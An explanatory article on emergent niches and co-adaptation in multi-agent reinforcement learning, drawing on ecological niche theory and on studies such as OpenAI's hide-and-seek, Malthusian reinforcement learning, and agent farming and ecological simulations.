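# Emergent niches and co-adaptation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

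## What a niche is when the other inhabitants are learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards for the results of its actions, and its learning algorithm shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. The reward for a behaviour also depends on what the other agents do. Because they are learning too, a behaviour that was useless early in training can become rewarding later, even if the physical surroundings haven't changed. Such an opportunity is an emergent niche, and the mutual adjustment that opens and closes these niches is co-adaptation. Both terms come from biology, and the analogy fits some aspects of multi-agent learning better than others.

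### Several learners in one game

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes learning by a single agent as a loop in which the agent observes the state of the environment, acts, receives a reward, and updates its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations. The agent learns to maximise its return, which is the sum of the remaining rewards in an episode (one run of the task), usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

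The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of N agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. Transitions and rewards depend on the joint action, meaning the actions of all the agents. In most versions the agents act simultaneously, so none can see the others' actions before choosing its own.

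What one agent ought to do in such a game depends on the rest. A best response is the policy that earns most against a fixed set of other policies, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, write the condition as

U_i(π′_i, π_−i) ≤ U_i(π), for every agent i and every alternative policy π′_i

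where π is the full set of policies, π_−i is everyone's policy except agent i's, and U_i is agent i's expected return. No agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. (The amount that a best response could still gain is called exploitability.)

This is a weak property. In Herrmann and Abel's prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player loses 3, although each would lose only 1 if both cooperated. Their coordination game has two equilibria, in which both players make the same choice, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random, for an expected return of zero.

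An equilibrium describes where learning might stop, but reaching one is difficult because each agent's world contains other agents that are also learning. The simplest approach is for each agent to treat the others as part of its environment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, calls such an agent an independent learner. The convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms assume a stationary problem, where the same action in the same state always has the same expected consequences. This assumption holds once the other agents have stopped learning, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that single-agent methods then suffice. While the others are still learning, independent learners may never converge, though the 2019 survey adds that they often perform acceptably in practice.

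This difficulty is called non-stationarity, and rock-paper-scissors is the usual illustration. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a game in which one agent develops a preference for paper, its opponent learns to favour scissors, the first agent reacts to the scissors, and so on, while the rules stay the same.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, makes this precise by separating the game that everybody shares from the problem that one agent faces. Suppose the other agents (the peers) keep their policies fixed during each episode and update them only between episodes. Then one can average over what the peers do and get an ordinary single-agent problem for episode e, in which the expected reward for taking action a in state s is

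R_e(s, a) = Σ_b R(s, a, b) · π_e(b | s)

Here b runs over the peers' joint actions, and π_e(b | s) is the probability that they choose b. The same averaging gives the transition probabilities. The shared game's reward function R is fixed, but R_e changes as the peers learn because it depends on π_e. Malenfant also shows that R_e can change by at most 2 · R_max · D from one episode to the next, where R_max is the largest reward in the game and D is the largest change in the peers' action probabilities in any state. The problem therefore changes slowly if the peers learn slowly. The reduction can fail if the peers learn within an episode or carry memories from one episode to the next, unless the state is enlarged to include what they remember.

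*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the environment do not. Rising rewards are therefore poor evidence that the agent has found anything. Maisonhaute and colleagues similarly point out that an agent cannot easily tell whether its reward improved because of its own update or because another agent changed.

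### What biologists mean by a niche

Ecologists define a niche relative to an organism, whereas in everyday speech it is a vacant slot. *Niche construction in ecology*, an online introduction, explains that they do so because organisms determine which features of their surroundings matter to them. In an example from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, stones are part of a thrush's environment and tree bark is part of a woodpecker's, even where both birds could reach both. G. E. Hutchinson (1957) pictured a niche as a region in a space with one dimension for each condition or resource relevant to the population. John Odling-Smee and colleagues later proposed defining it as the sum of all the natural selection pressures acting on a population, which allows the niche to change.

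Other species affect a niche through competition. The principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species relying on the same limited resources cannot coexist indefinitely. One will be at least slightly better at living on a scarce supply, and it will reduce that supply to a level at which the other declines. Species that coexist should therefore differ in what, where or when they eat. The principle applies only loosely to learning agents, because a learner that is outcompeted usually keeps collecting poor rewards while its algorithm changes its policy, instead of dying out as a species would. Unless the designer removes the losers, crowding should change learners' behaviour more often than it eliminates them.

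Organisms also change the conditions under which they compete. Odling-Smee coined the term niche construction for this in 1988, and the University of St Andrews defines it as the process by which organisms alter their environment and so change the natural selection acting on themselves and others. A beaver's dam, for example, changes which traits help an animal survive in that valley. George Williams took the opposite view, writing in 1992 that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa". Lewontin spent years attacking that view.

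The St Andrews guide gives three criteria, from work by Blake Matthews and colleagues (2014). The organism must significantly modify environmental conditions, the modification must influence selection on some recipient, and the recipient must evolve in response. Only meeting the third shows that niche construction affected evolution, and it is the most demanding. None of the criteria requires intent, so by-products such as waste count as much as nests do.

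A dam can outlast the beavers that built it, so later generations of beavers and other species can inherit selection pressures that the builders altered. Biologists call this ecological inheritance. A learning agent can likewise change which behaviors earn another agent reward, both through its current actions and through lasting changes it has already made to their shared environment.

Biologists define "niche construction" broadly enough to include migration, because an animal that moves changes the conditions it lives under. For a reinforcement learner, moving is one more action, so the term is best kept for lasting changes to the environment that alter which behaviors are rewarded there afterwards. Such changes do not necessarily make room for others. *Niche construction in ecology* describes a model by Kylafis and Loreau (2011) in which niche construction can help competitors coexist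 or intensify the competition between them, depending on conditions. In another model, by Krakauer, Page and Erwin (2009), the builders of a shared resource suffer a tragedy of the commons, and competition tends to eliminate them.

### The autocurriculum argument

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for applying these ideas to machine learning. It is a DeepMind position paper, described in its subtitle as a manifesto, and it reports no new experiments.

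Leibo and colleagues open with a solitaire version of Go, in which a lone player places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge of the board, and once the player discovers this, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. A learner alone in its environment can't become cleverer than that environment requires, so researchers who want more capable agents have to keep designing new environments. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". They suggest that living things escaped it because each species' innovations change the environment to which others must adapt. For example, early photosynthesisers put oxygen into the atmosphere, which allowed organisms that depend on oxygen to evolve.

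Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in the value of a policy relative to other policies. A challenge can make an existing policy worse, as when prey evolve countermeasures and a way of hunting stops working. It can also make other policies viable, as when an animal drifts to an uninhabited island and can live by foraging strategies that competition would have ruled out on the mainland. In both cases, the learner tries new behavior without setting out to explore, because it follows its best current estimate of what is most rewarding and the rewards have changed. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

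When learners generate the challenges for one another, the resulting sequence is an autocurriculum. In the competitive case, player two changes strategy, player one's best response changes with it, player one learns to carry out the new best response, and player two then has a reason to change again. Carrying it out is a learning problem of its own. "Attack from the left" is a strategy, but an agent that controls only its own small movements has to discover which sequence of them amounts to an attack from the left. That is where Leibo and colleagues expect innovation, since a shift in strategy can dislodge a learner from a mediocre routine in which it would otherwise have stayed. (Simulated games of hide-and-seek later supplied a much-cited demonstration.)

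Cooperation can drive the process too. A group that overuses a common pasture may solve the problem by limiting grazing and punishing those who break the limit. But punishing takes effort, and each member would rather somebody else did it. Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving one social dilemma generally creates another elsewhere.

Leibo and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a supply of new challenges. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the population can cycle through the same challenges. The particular ways of playing may differ each time, but the learners gain nothing that accumulates. Forgetting can have the same effect in self-play, where an agent trains against versions of itself. If the newest version can no longer beat an old one, strategies abandoned long ago start to work again. Successful self-play systems therefore tend to train against a large and varied set of past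 policies as well as the latest.

"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" predicts that games with few strategies will approach a Nash equilibrium, while games as large as chess and Go will keep producing novelty for much longer. Its answer to whether autocurricula are varied enough to solve the "problem problem" is "Perhaps not". Animals have lived among competitors for hundreds of millions of years and mostly did not accumulate innovations the way humans have. The paper attributes this difference to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which keeps them from cycling through the same strategies. That seems plausible, but it is a conjecture about human history, and it explains much of human innovation by memory rather than interaction.

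### A working definition

To decide whether a niche is there, one needs something to compute. Let u(p; others, environment) be the expected return of an agent that follows policy p, given the policies of the other agents and the present condition of the environment. The gain of p is

G(p) = u(p; others, environment) − u(reference policy; others, environment)

A niche exists when G(p) is positive. It is an emergent niche if G(p) was zero or negative before the others learned.

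The reference policy has to be stated every time, because the same behaviour can occupy a niche relative to doing nothing but not relative to copying the residents (the agents already present and adapted). The reference can also be what the agent itself did before. Both terms use the same other agents and the same environment, so G reflects what p would earn against the residents as they behave now. They may well behave differently once an agent starts doing p.

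Listing "others" and "environment" separately distinguishes two ways the other agents can make p rewarding. If p is rewarding because of how they currently behave, the niche should disappear when they leave or change their behaviour, but if it is rewarding because they altered the environment, the niche can remain after they leave.

A challenge in the sense of Leibo and colleagues is then a change in G, and a niche opens when a challenge raises G from zero or below to a positive value. The island case shows why "emergent" needs its condition about learning. The newcomer benefits from foraging because competitors are absent, which makes this a niche, but not an emergent one, since no other animal had to learn anything.

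Counting emergent niches does not measure innovation, because they can keep appearing in a game that produces nothing new. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the reference policy is "play rock". Against an untrained opponent that chooses at random, every action has an expected return of 0, so G(paper) = 0 and there is no niche. If the opponent learns to play rock every time, paper earns 1 and rock earns 0, so G(paper) = 1 and, by the definition, an emergent niche has opened. The niche closes when the opponent moves on and reopens when it returns to rock, and this cycle can repeat without end.

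### Two patches

A foraging example illustrates the definition when the environment offers a real choice. Food patch A yields 12 units per day and patch B yields 5. Occupants of a patch split its yield equally. All the residents are on A when a newcomer arrives, and the reference policy is to copy the residents.

| Residents on A | Newcomer copies them (A) | Newcomer goes to B | G(go to B) |
|---|---|---|---|
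| 0 | 12 | 5 | −7 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | +2 |

With one resident on patch A, the newcomer would get 6 on A and 5 on patch B, so A is the better choice. With two residents on A, the newcomer would get only 4 there, so B becomes the better choice. B itself has not changed, so inspecting B alone would not explain why the newcomer now does better there.

The table varies the number of residents, but learning alone can open the niche even if that number stays at two. Suppose the residents begin untrained and each chooses a patch with equal probability. A newcomer to A then has it alone a quarter of the time, shares it with one other half the time and shares it with both a quarter of the time, so its expected take is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The same calculation for B gives about 2.9, so G(go to B) is about −4.1. Once both residents learn that A is the richer patch and settle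 there, the newcomer's expected take from copying them falls to 4, its take from going to B rises to 5, and G becomes +1. This niche is emergent in the full sense because the population size and the patch yields have not changed. It is also a small example of Malenfant's formula, since the sharing rule stayed fixed and only the probabilities with which the peers apply it changed.

Now suppose the residents had worn patch A down, so that it yields 4 a day instead of 12, and then left. An agent arriving at the empty site would get 4 on A and 5 on B. The niche on B would have outlasted the agents that created it, which is ecological inheritance. If the residents had only crowded A, it would have returned to 12 as soon as they left, and the niche on B would have disappeared.

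### An agent that switches and an agent that arrives

In the earlier example, two residents on an unspoiled patch A each earn 6. If one of them moved to B, it would get 5, so neither can gain by switching and the pair is in a Nash equilibrium. A is the better patch for each agent whatever the other does, so this is the only equilibrium for two agents. There is still a niche on B for a third agent.

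An equilibrium rules out gains for an existing agent that changes its policy, but it doesn't rule out gains for an additional agent. A Markov game's definition includes its number of agents, and an equilibrium is a property of the policies in that game, so adding a third agent to a two-agent game makes a different game. A designer who has trained a population until no member can improve therefore still has to test whether an entrant could gain. An entrant is an agent that starts learning or is introduced after the residents have adapted.

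The entrant's choice also affects the residents. If it goes to B, they still get 6 each, and the niche is full because a fourth agent would get only 2.5 on B, compared with 4 on A. If it copies the residents, all three get 4. Any one of them could then get 5 by moving to B, so the entrant has created an opening for the residents. Three independent learners that all react simultaneously to the previous day's crowding would all move to B and get about 1.7 each, then all return to A, and repeat this cycle forever. Learners that adjust in small steps, or at different times, are more likely to end up with two on A and one on B.

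Biologists have two concepts close to these. One is invasion fitness, the rate at which a rare newcomer type grows in numbers under the conditions that the residents have set. If it is positive, the newcomers can spread. G is similar when the reference policy is the residents' own, but the textbook invader is too rare to affect the residents, whereas a third agent that joins two others and copies them cuts each resident's share by a third.

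Evolutionary stability is the corresponding property of a resident strategy. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T), where E(X, Y) is what X earns against Y. S must therefore be a best response to itself, and if T does equally well against S, S must do better against T than T does against itself. Going to A is evolutionarily stable when agents meet in pairs, because it earns 6 against itself and the alternative earns 5. Like Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability does not cover what happens here when a third animal arrives, because the mutant in the definition replaces a resident in the pair.

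The larger difference is that fitness counts offspring, so a type that does well becomes more common by definition, whereas a return is only a score. Some training schemes link return to population size, such as the Malthusian reinforcement learning that Leibo and colleagues describe, in which subpopulations grow in proportion to their success. But in an ordinary run with a fixed set of learners, an agent can occupy a high-return niche indefinitely without a second agent like it ever appearing.

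## How one learner's success opens a niche for another

What other agents learn can open a niche in at least four ways. Opponents may settle on a tactic with a weakness that a counter-strategy can exploit. Agents may crowd into one activity until another becomes more rewarding. One agent's work may make a different kind of work more productive. Agents may also make lasting changes to the environment.

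### Counter-strategies in hide-and-seek

The best-known counter-strategy comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a physics simulator. Each game has randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects in front of them, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

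A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and no agent receives a reward. After that, each hider gets +1 at every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite rewards, and an agent that goes too far outside the play area loses 10. No reward depends on touching a box or a ramp, so agents should learn to use them only if this affects who sees whom.

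The agents learned by self-play with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. In the main experiments, hiders and seekers shared the same network weights, and each agent's observations included its team. Agents with separate networks went through the same stages but needed more games.

| Episodes so far | New behaviour | What made it pay |
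|---|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase, hiders run away | The reward for seeing or staying hidden |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | Seekers who chase |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | Shelters that stop a seeker on foot |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | Seekers who use ramps |
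| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes to the shelters | Ramps locked out of reach, boxes left unlocked |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Seekers who surf |

Surfing exploits a quirk of the simulator that lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't on the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. A seeker therefore brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp onto the box, and rides to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and the two that followed surprised them.

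The ramp stage fits the definition of a niche well. Let p be "fetch a ramp and carry it to the hiders", with chasing on foot as the reference policy. While the hiders only run, fetching a ramp wastes time, so G(p) should be negative. Once they sit in locked shelters, a seeker on foot loses 1 at every step, while a seeker with a ramp can get in, so G(p) becomes positive. G(p) falls again when the hiders learn to lock the ramps away. On the published counts, seekers took about 75 million episodes to learn to use the ramps and hiders took about 10 million to learn to lock them away, so a niche can stay empty for a long time.

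The form of a counter-strategy depends on the environment. Baker and colleagues also ran a simpler version with a single room in one corner, where agents could lock boxes but not ramps. The hiders again learned to keep the ramp from the seekers, this time by pulling it into the room before blocking the doors.

Some of Baker and colleagues' training runs never reached ramp defence. The default setup, which used batches of 64,000 short chunks of experience, got there after 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes, somewhat more than the 110 million in their account of the stages. Halving the batch size barely changed the number of episodes needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged. In the default setup, the critic, which is the part of the learner that estimates future returns, had access to the full state of the game during training. When the critic was restricted to what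 the agent could observe, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of computation.

Less varied games also produced fewer stages. With walls, the agents reached all six stages even when each side had one agent and there were seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, they reached four stages when team sizes varied and two when each side had one agent. In most of those two-stage runs, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as movable shields. Baker and colleagues attribute the lost stages to reduced randomization. Removing the walls also took away a ready-made part of a shelter, which could also explain the loss, and their results don't separate the two explanations.

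Reward was a poor guide to these changes in strategy. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Box locking during the preparation phase, for example, rose as the hiders learned to build shelters and again as they learned to stop surfing.

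To test whether agents could learn to handle the boxes without opponents, Baker and colleagues rewarded them for reaching states they had rarely visited. The agents moved the boxes a good deal when a state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, but much less when it also included rotation and velocity, or everything the agents observed. A designer using this method would therefore have to choose in advance which features are interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponents determine which objects matter.

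It's less clear that the six stages taught the agents a general skill. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than both comparison groups on three of five separate tests, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. But on the tests of moving and arranging objects, policies from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. The agents had learned a series of responses to particular opponents, and much of what they learned may not transfer to other tasks.

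#### The 2026 run with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, returns to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained foundation model, which already has broad knowledge of objects and tools. One hider prepares the scene, then one seeker takes over. Both see only first-person images, which a neural network renders from the simulated geometry, and act by writing short Python programs.

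These agents learn by adding to a "playbook" of written skill files, not by reinforcement learning. Each role has its own playbook, which starts empty. After every round of five games, each role reviews its own programs and images, identifies failures and adds new files for the next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (within 50 games).

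Comparing 20 games with 25 million would be misleading. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to discover that a box can block a doorway. The pretrained agents already had general knowledge of this kind and had to turn it into working movements, but they also had to judge distances from images, which was harder than receiving object positions directly, as the 2019 agents did. The games also differed. The abstract of *AgentGarten* presents 4 rounds against millions as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but the body of the report more reasonably cautions that the figures are not a direct ratio of sample efficiency.

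In both studies, shelters came first and ramps later. This order is expected if shelters made ramps worth using, but a single recorded run is weak evidence. A pretrained agent may know from the start that a ramp can get it over a wall, but it gains nothing from that knowledge until another agent is hiding behind a wall. Prior knowledge should therefore shorten the delay before an agent fills a niche without changing when the niche opens.

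### Crowding in a sea of clams

Hide-and-seek sets two teams against each other, but agents can also push one another into new behaviour without opposing aims, by getting in each other's way. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) introduces a training method based on this effect. The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes make populations grow.

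A species in their method is a set of individuals that share one policy network, and an island is a separate copy of the environment. Before each episode, the program assigns every individual to an island at random, according to probabilities μ(i) that its species maintains. All members of the species then contribute experience to its network, wherever they played. After the episode, the probabilities shift towards islands where the species did well. Each island i has a weight w_i, with μ(i) = exp(w_i) / Σ_k exp(w_k), and the published update works out for one island j as

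w_j ← w_j + α · μ(j) · [f_j − Σ_i μ(i) f_i], where f_i = φ_i − η log μ(i)

Here φ_i is the average return of the species' members on island i, and α sets the speed of adjustment. An island's weight rises if the average return there is higher than the species' overall average. For example, if a species is split evenly between two islands and earns 6 on the first and 4 on the second, the first weight rises by 0.5α and the second falls by 0.5α. The η term gives a bonus to rarely chosen islands, which keeps some individuals on the poorer ones.

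Leibo and colleagues keep the total number of individuals fixed to limit computation, so one island can gain population only if others lose it. They accept that this is closer to migration than to growth. But the local effect is the one Malthus described, because success on an island draws in more agents, which make the same success harder to repeat.

This was tested in a game called Clamity. Agents start as larvae that can swim, and at any moment an agent can settle and become a clam, which can't move. Its shell grows, and it earns reward by filtering food at a rate proportional to the shell's size. Two clams whose shells touch get no food. Rich nutrient patches lie more than ten steps from the start, and an agent that settles beside one earns much more.

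A lone learner has little chance of finding the patches. Leibo and colleagues give the return from settling in open water at step t as (250 − t) · r, where r is the reward per step and 250 is the length of the episode. Settling one step sooner therefore always earns r more, so a learner that follows its rewards learns to settle immediately and keeps doing so. To find a patch, it would have to swim in one direction for several steps, seeing nothing new and giving up food at each step.

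In a crowd, an agent can earn more by moving before it settles. All the larvae start close together, so if they all settle immediately, their shells touch and they earn nothing. Suppose an agent needs five steps to get clear of its neighbours. Those steps would lower its return by 5r if it were alone, but they raise it from 0 to about 245r among residents that have learned to settle immediately. As more agents spread out, the nearest free ground gets further away, until some agents reach the patches.

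Strictly, the patches aren't an emergent niche, because even an agent alone in the sea earns more reward by settling beside one than by settling at once. Crowding made the journey to them rewarding, whereas each move along the way reduces a lone agent's reward. The autocurriculum manifesto described this as exploration by exploitation, and it can matter even when the best behaviour was available all along.

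Leibo and colleagues tested every agent alone to compare the training methods fairly. Agents trained with changing island populations swam to the patches consistently once they had found them, although most of their experience came from crowded islands. Agents trained alone, on 32 solitary islands in parallel, never left the starting area. When lone agents received an extra curiosity reward for encountering things they predicted badly, they occasionally found the patches, mostly early in training, but too rarely to show up in the averaged results.

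The remaining comparison held the population at 32 agents per island. These agents also found the patches, which suggests that crowding is the main cause and a changing population is not essential. But they seemed to find the patches less reliably, and they eventually went back to settling immediately. Leibo and colleagues qualify both differences with "apparently". They chose 32 because the best islands in the changing-population runs had converged on about that size. A designer without those runs wouldn't know the right number, and finding it may be the main practical advantage of letting the population change.

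### Complementary work among plant-eaters

The same paper includes a second game, Allelopathy, in which some neighbours help an agent, whereas every neighbour in Clamity is a hindrance. Two types of shrub, A and B, grow in an open field, and the more shrubs of one type stand nearby, the less likely a seed of the other is to grow. The agents are herbivores that can eat both. An agent's reward rises, up to 250, as it keeps eating the same type, and drops to 1 when it switches.

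Agents therefore earn more reward by specialising, and more still if another agent specialises in the other plant. An agent that eats only A clears A away, which lets B grow faster, and an agent that eats only B helps A grow in the same way. Neither agent needs to intend this or even notice the other. A slight initial preference is enough to start the process. If one agent happens to eat a little more A, B becomes more rewarding for its neighbour, and when the neighbour turns to B, A becomes more rewarding for the first agent.

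Leibo and colleagues compared four species of 240 individuals with a single species of 960, using 60 islands in both cases. The four species earned higher returns, in total and per individual. The busiest islands ended with about the same number of individuals in both conditions, but the four species reached that number more slowly and maintained a higher return per individual along the way.

A single species has a harder task because all its members share the same network, which has to contain both ways of feeding and a rule for choosing between them. Since every member runs the same policy, the rule can split them between A and B only by using differences in what each one observes. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to be a blacksmith if it stands on the left and a farmer if it stands on the right. Agents that see only part of the field may have no such cue and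 no way to tell how many others have already chosen A.

With separate species, each network can learn one way of feeding, and the populations on each island adjust the proportions. The comparison doesn't completely isolate this advantage, because four species also have four times the total network capacity, and a single larger network might have closed some of the gap. This kind of specialisation is still possible with shared weights. In hide-and-seek, where the agents also shared a network, hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same shelter, and teams of three locked 36% more boxes during preparation than a hider working alone.

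Complementary work can open a niche that benefits the whole group without rewarding its members equally. In a biased version of the game, A is much more common but never yields a reward of more than 8 per shrub, while B can still yield up to 250. All agents do better when both kinds of specialist are present, but the B-eaters do far better than the A-eaters, so each agent would rather leave A to another. The four species came out ahead in this version too.

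### Lasting change on a farm and a beach

The opening in Allelopathy lasts only while the herbivores keep eating A, which would otherwise grow back and suppress B again. Niche construction can leave a more durable opening. Two recent simulations provide examples, one with reinforcement learners and one with evolution.

#### Learning to farm

In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) asked when learners that could live by foraging would take up farming instead. Their world is a grid of 900 cells with a patch of water in the middle. Three kinds of plant grow there: an edible crop, an inedible weed that drives out the crop, and a wild plant that sprouts at random and gives a small fixed reward.

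Agents can carry water and seeds, remove weeds, harvest plants and protect the cells around them. Their work carries over from one season to the next, as summers and winters of 20 steps alternate. Plants die in winter, but their seeds stay in the ground, so weeding this summer affects which plant comes up next summer. An episode lasts 1,024 steps, enough for about 25 such years. (Hamon and colleagues also give the figure as 40, which doesn't fit the length of the seasons.)

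In the published reward formula, a crop's value depends heavily on watering. A wild plant gives a reward of 1, while a fully grown crop gives 0.5 plus another 0.5 for each step its cell was watered that season. The crop is therefore worth more than a wild plant only if agents have watered it for at least two steps.

Each agent trained its own network with PPO for a million episodes, using only its own experience. The main runs had four agents. They began by foraging. Where wild food was scarce, they gradually switched to farming, which was fully established after about 500,000 episodes. They moved around less, weeded in summer, and spread water and seeds in winter. Before training, the crop did no better with agents around than without them.

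Two conditions had to hold for the agents to farm. Wild food had to be scarce, because agents with plenty of it kept foraging. Hamon and colleagues think farming would still have earned more reward, and they interpret foraging as a local optimum, much like settling at once in Clamity. The agents also had to give weight to distant rewards. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its value, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, as in the successful runs, a harvest one year (40 steps) ahead keeps 96% of its value. With γ = 0.9 it would keep about 1.5%, too little to justify much effort now.

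So far, the agents might only be making a niche for themselves. The clearest case of a niche opening for other agents appears in larger groups. Once some agents water and weed, another can harvest the crop without helping, which works only because the others have learned to farm. Hamon and colleagues call such agents cheaters and attribute the failure of farming in groups of more than about five to them. When agents kept their positions from one episode to the next, the limit rose to about ten.

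The explanation is plausible and resembles the ecological model in which the builders of a shared resource suffer a tragedy of the commons. But the group-size results mainly show that watering and weeding stopped. Adding learners also makes each agent's problem less stationary, which could hinder the discovery of farming even if nobody cheated.

Farming survived in larger groups when Hamon and colleagues let agents reproduce. An agent whose reward passed an upper threshold produced a new agent with a copy of its policy, and one whose reward fell below a lower threshold died. The population could grow to 32 agents, and the crop grew with it. This adds natural selection to reinforcement learning, and it copies successful cheaters as readily as successful farmers. Hamon and colleagues call it social learning, although no agent observes or teaches another.

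They also varied the supply of wild food during training, from plentiful to scarce and back to plentiful. The agents took up farming when wild food became scarce and kept farming after it returned. Their policies carried over between episodes, and the farming skill they had learned probably earned more reward than foraging. Existing farmland can't explain why they kept farming, because the grid starts afresh in every episode.

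Hamon and colleagues support their account of lock-in with a simplified mathematical model that has no learning. In it, the share A of farmers changes according to

dA/dt = A(1 − A)(π_A − π_F)

where π_A and π_F are the payoffs of farming and foraging. Farming takes over when the wild plant's regrowth rate falls below one threshold, and foraging returns only after the rate has risen past a second, higher one. Between the two, the population stays with whatever it was doing. The model shows that ecological feedback can produce lock-in, but it may not be what held the learners in place. In the model, the crop declines as wild food recovers, whereas the trained agents went on expanding it.

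#### Food left by the dead

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, run their worlds without resets, so later generations inherit whatever earlier ones left. Their agents receive no reward and don't learn during their lives. An agent that has gathered enough resources can produce a child, whose small neural network is a copy of the parent's with random changes. Policies improve only because some lineages survive and multiply, so agents benefit from a niche through survival and offspring rather than higher return.

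Every agent needs water, energy and biomass. Biomass is body material, and each agent must hold a fixed amount to exist and collect more to reproduce. The total biomass in the world never changes, and an agent that dies drops what it was carrying where it stood.

This rule has a large effect on a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other. In one run, the agents that started on dry land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of these then wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died there. By 50,000 steps the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled, and the sea could no longer support a large population. By 125,000 steps almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died at around 185,000 steps.

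Any agent that can walk inland, eat, and return to the water can use the same deposit. Bejjani and colleagues gave some populations a compass, which shows an agent which way it is facing. In a comparable run with a compass, the population at first shrank in the same way. At about 150,000 steps, some agents began to travel back and forth between sea and land to "mine" the biomass, and the population lasted the full 2 million steps.

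Bejjani and colleagues repeated the experiment on maps of five sizes, with four runs for each size. They counted a run as having mining if the free biomass on land fell by at least 10%. Mining appeared in 17 of 20 runs with a compass but in only one without, and 4 populations died out with a compass compared with 16 without. With a compass, mining appeared in every run on the three largest maps but in only 2 of 4 on the smallest, where 3 populations died out. In a further 192 runs on two map sizes, they estimated that mining started at about 35 times the rate with a compass (95% interval 14 to 89) and at about six times the rate on the larger map. They suggest that large populations are less likely to die out by chance and that they produce more mutations to select from.

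Agents that got lost and died on the beach clearly enlarged this niche by leaving biomass there. It fits the definition of an emergent niche only loosely, because some of the biomass was on land from the start and much of the rest came from agents that had adapted poorly or not at all. On one of the largest maps, dead agents also renewed the niche. After miners had cleared a beach, biomass built up again at its ends, and some groups took up mining a second time.

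### Telling the routes apart

When a new behaviour becomes advantageous, an observer can check which return changed, what happens to the residents when an agent adopts the behaviour, and whether the gain lasts after the residents leave.

| Route | What moved | Residents' return, compared with the newcomer staying away | If the residents leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-strategy | The old tactic earns less because opponents have learned to beat it | Falls | The gain disappears |
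| Crowding | The old activity earns less because many agents do it | Stays about the same | The gain disappears |
| Complementary work | The new activity earns more while others do theirs | Rises | The gain fades as the effects of their work wear off |
| Lasting change | The environment makes the new activity earn more, or the old one less | Depends on whether they still use what they changed | The gain remains until the change wears off |

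Counter-strategies and crowding are easy to confuse because both first appear as a fall in the reward for the old behaviour. They differ in how the new behaviour affects the residents. A seeker that gets over the wall reduces the hiders' reward at every step, whereas a clam that settles far away leaves its former neighbours' reward unchanged. The earlier two-patch example is also a case of crowding.

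These signs are less clear when two routes act together. In hide-and-seek, the opening is a counter-strategy that works through a change to the environment. A shelter resembles niche construction because it is a physical change that stays in place after the hiders stop building. But the seeker earns its reward by seeing hiders, so a ramp would gain it nothing at an empty shelter. The simulator also clears the boxes away after each game, and new shelters appear only because the hiders know how to build them.

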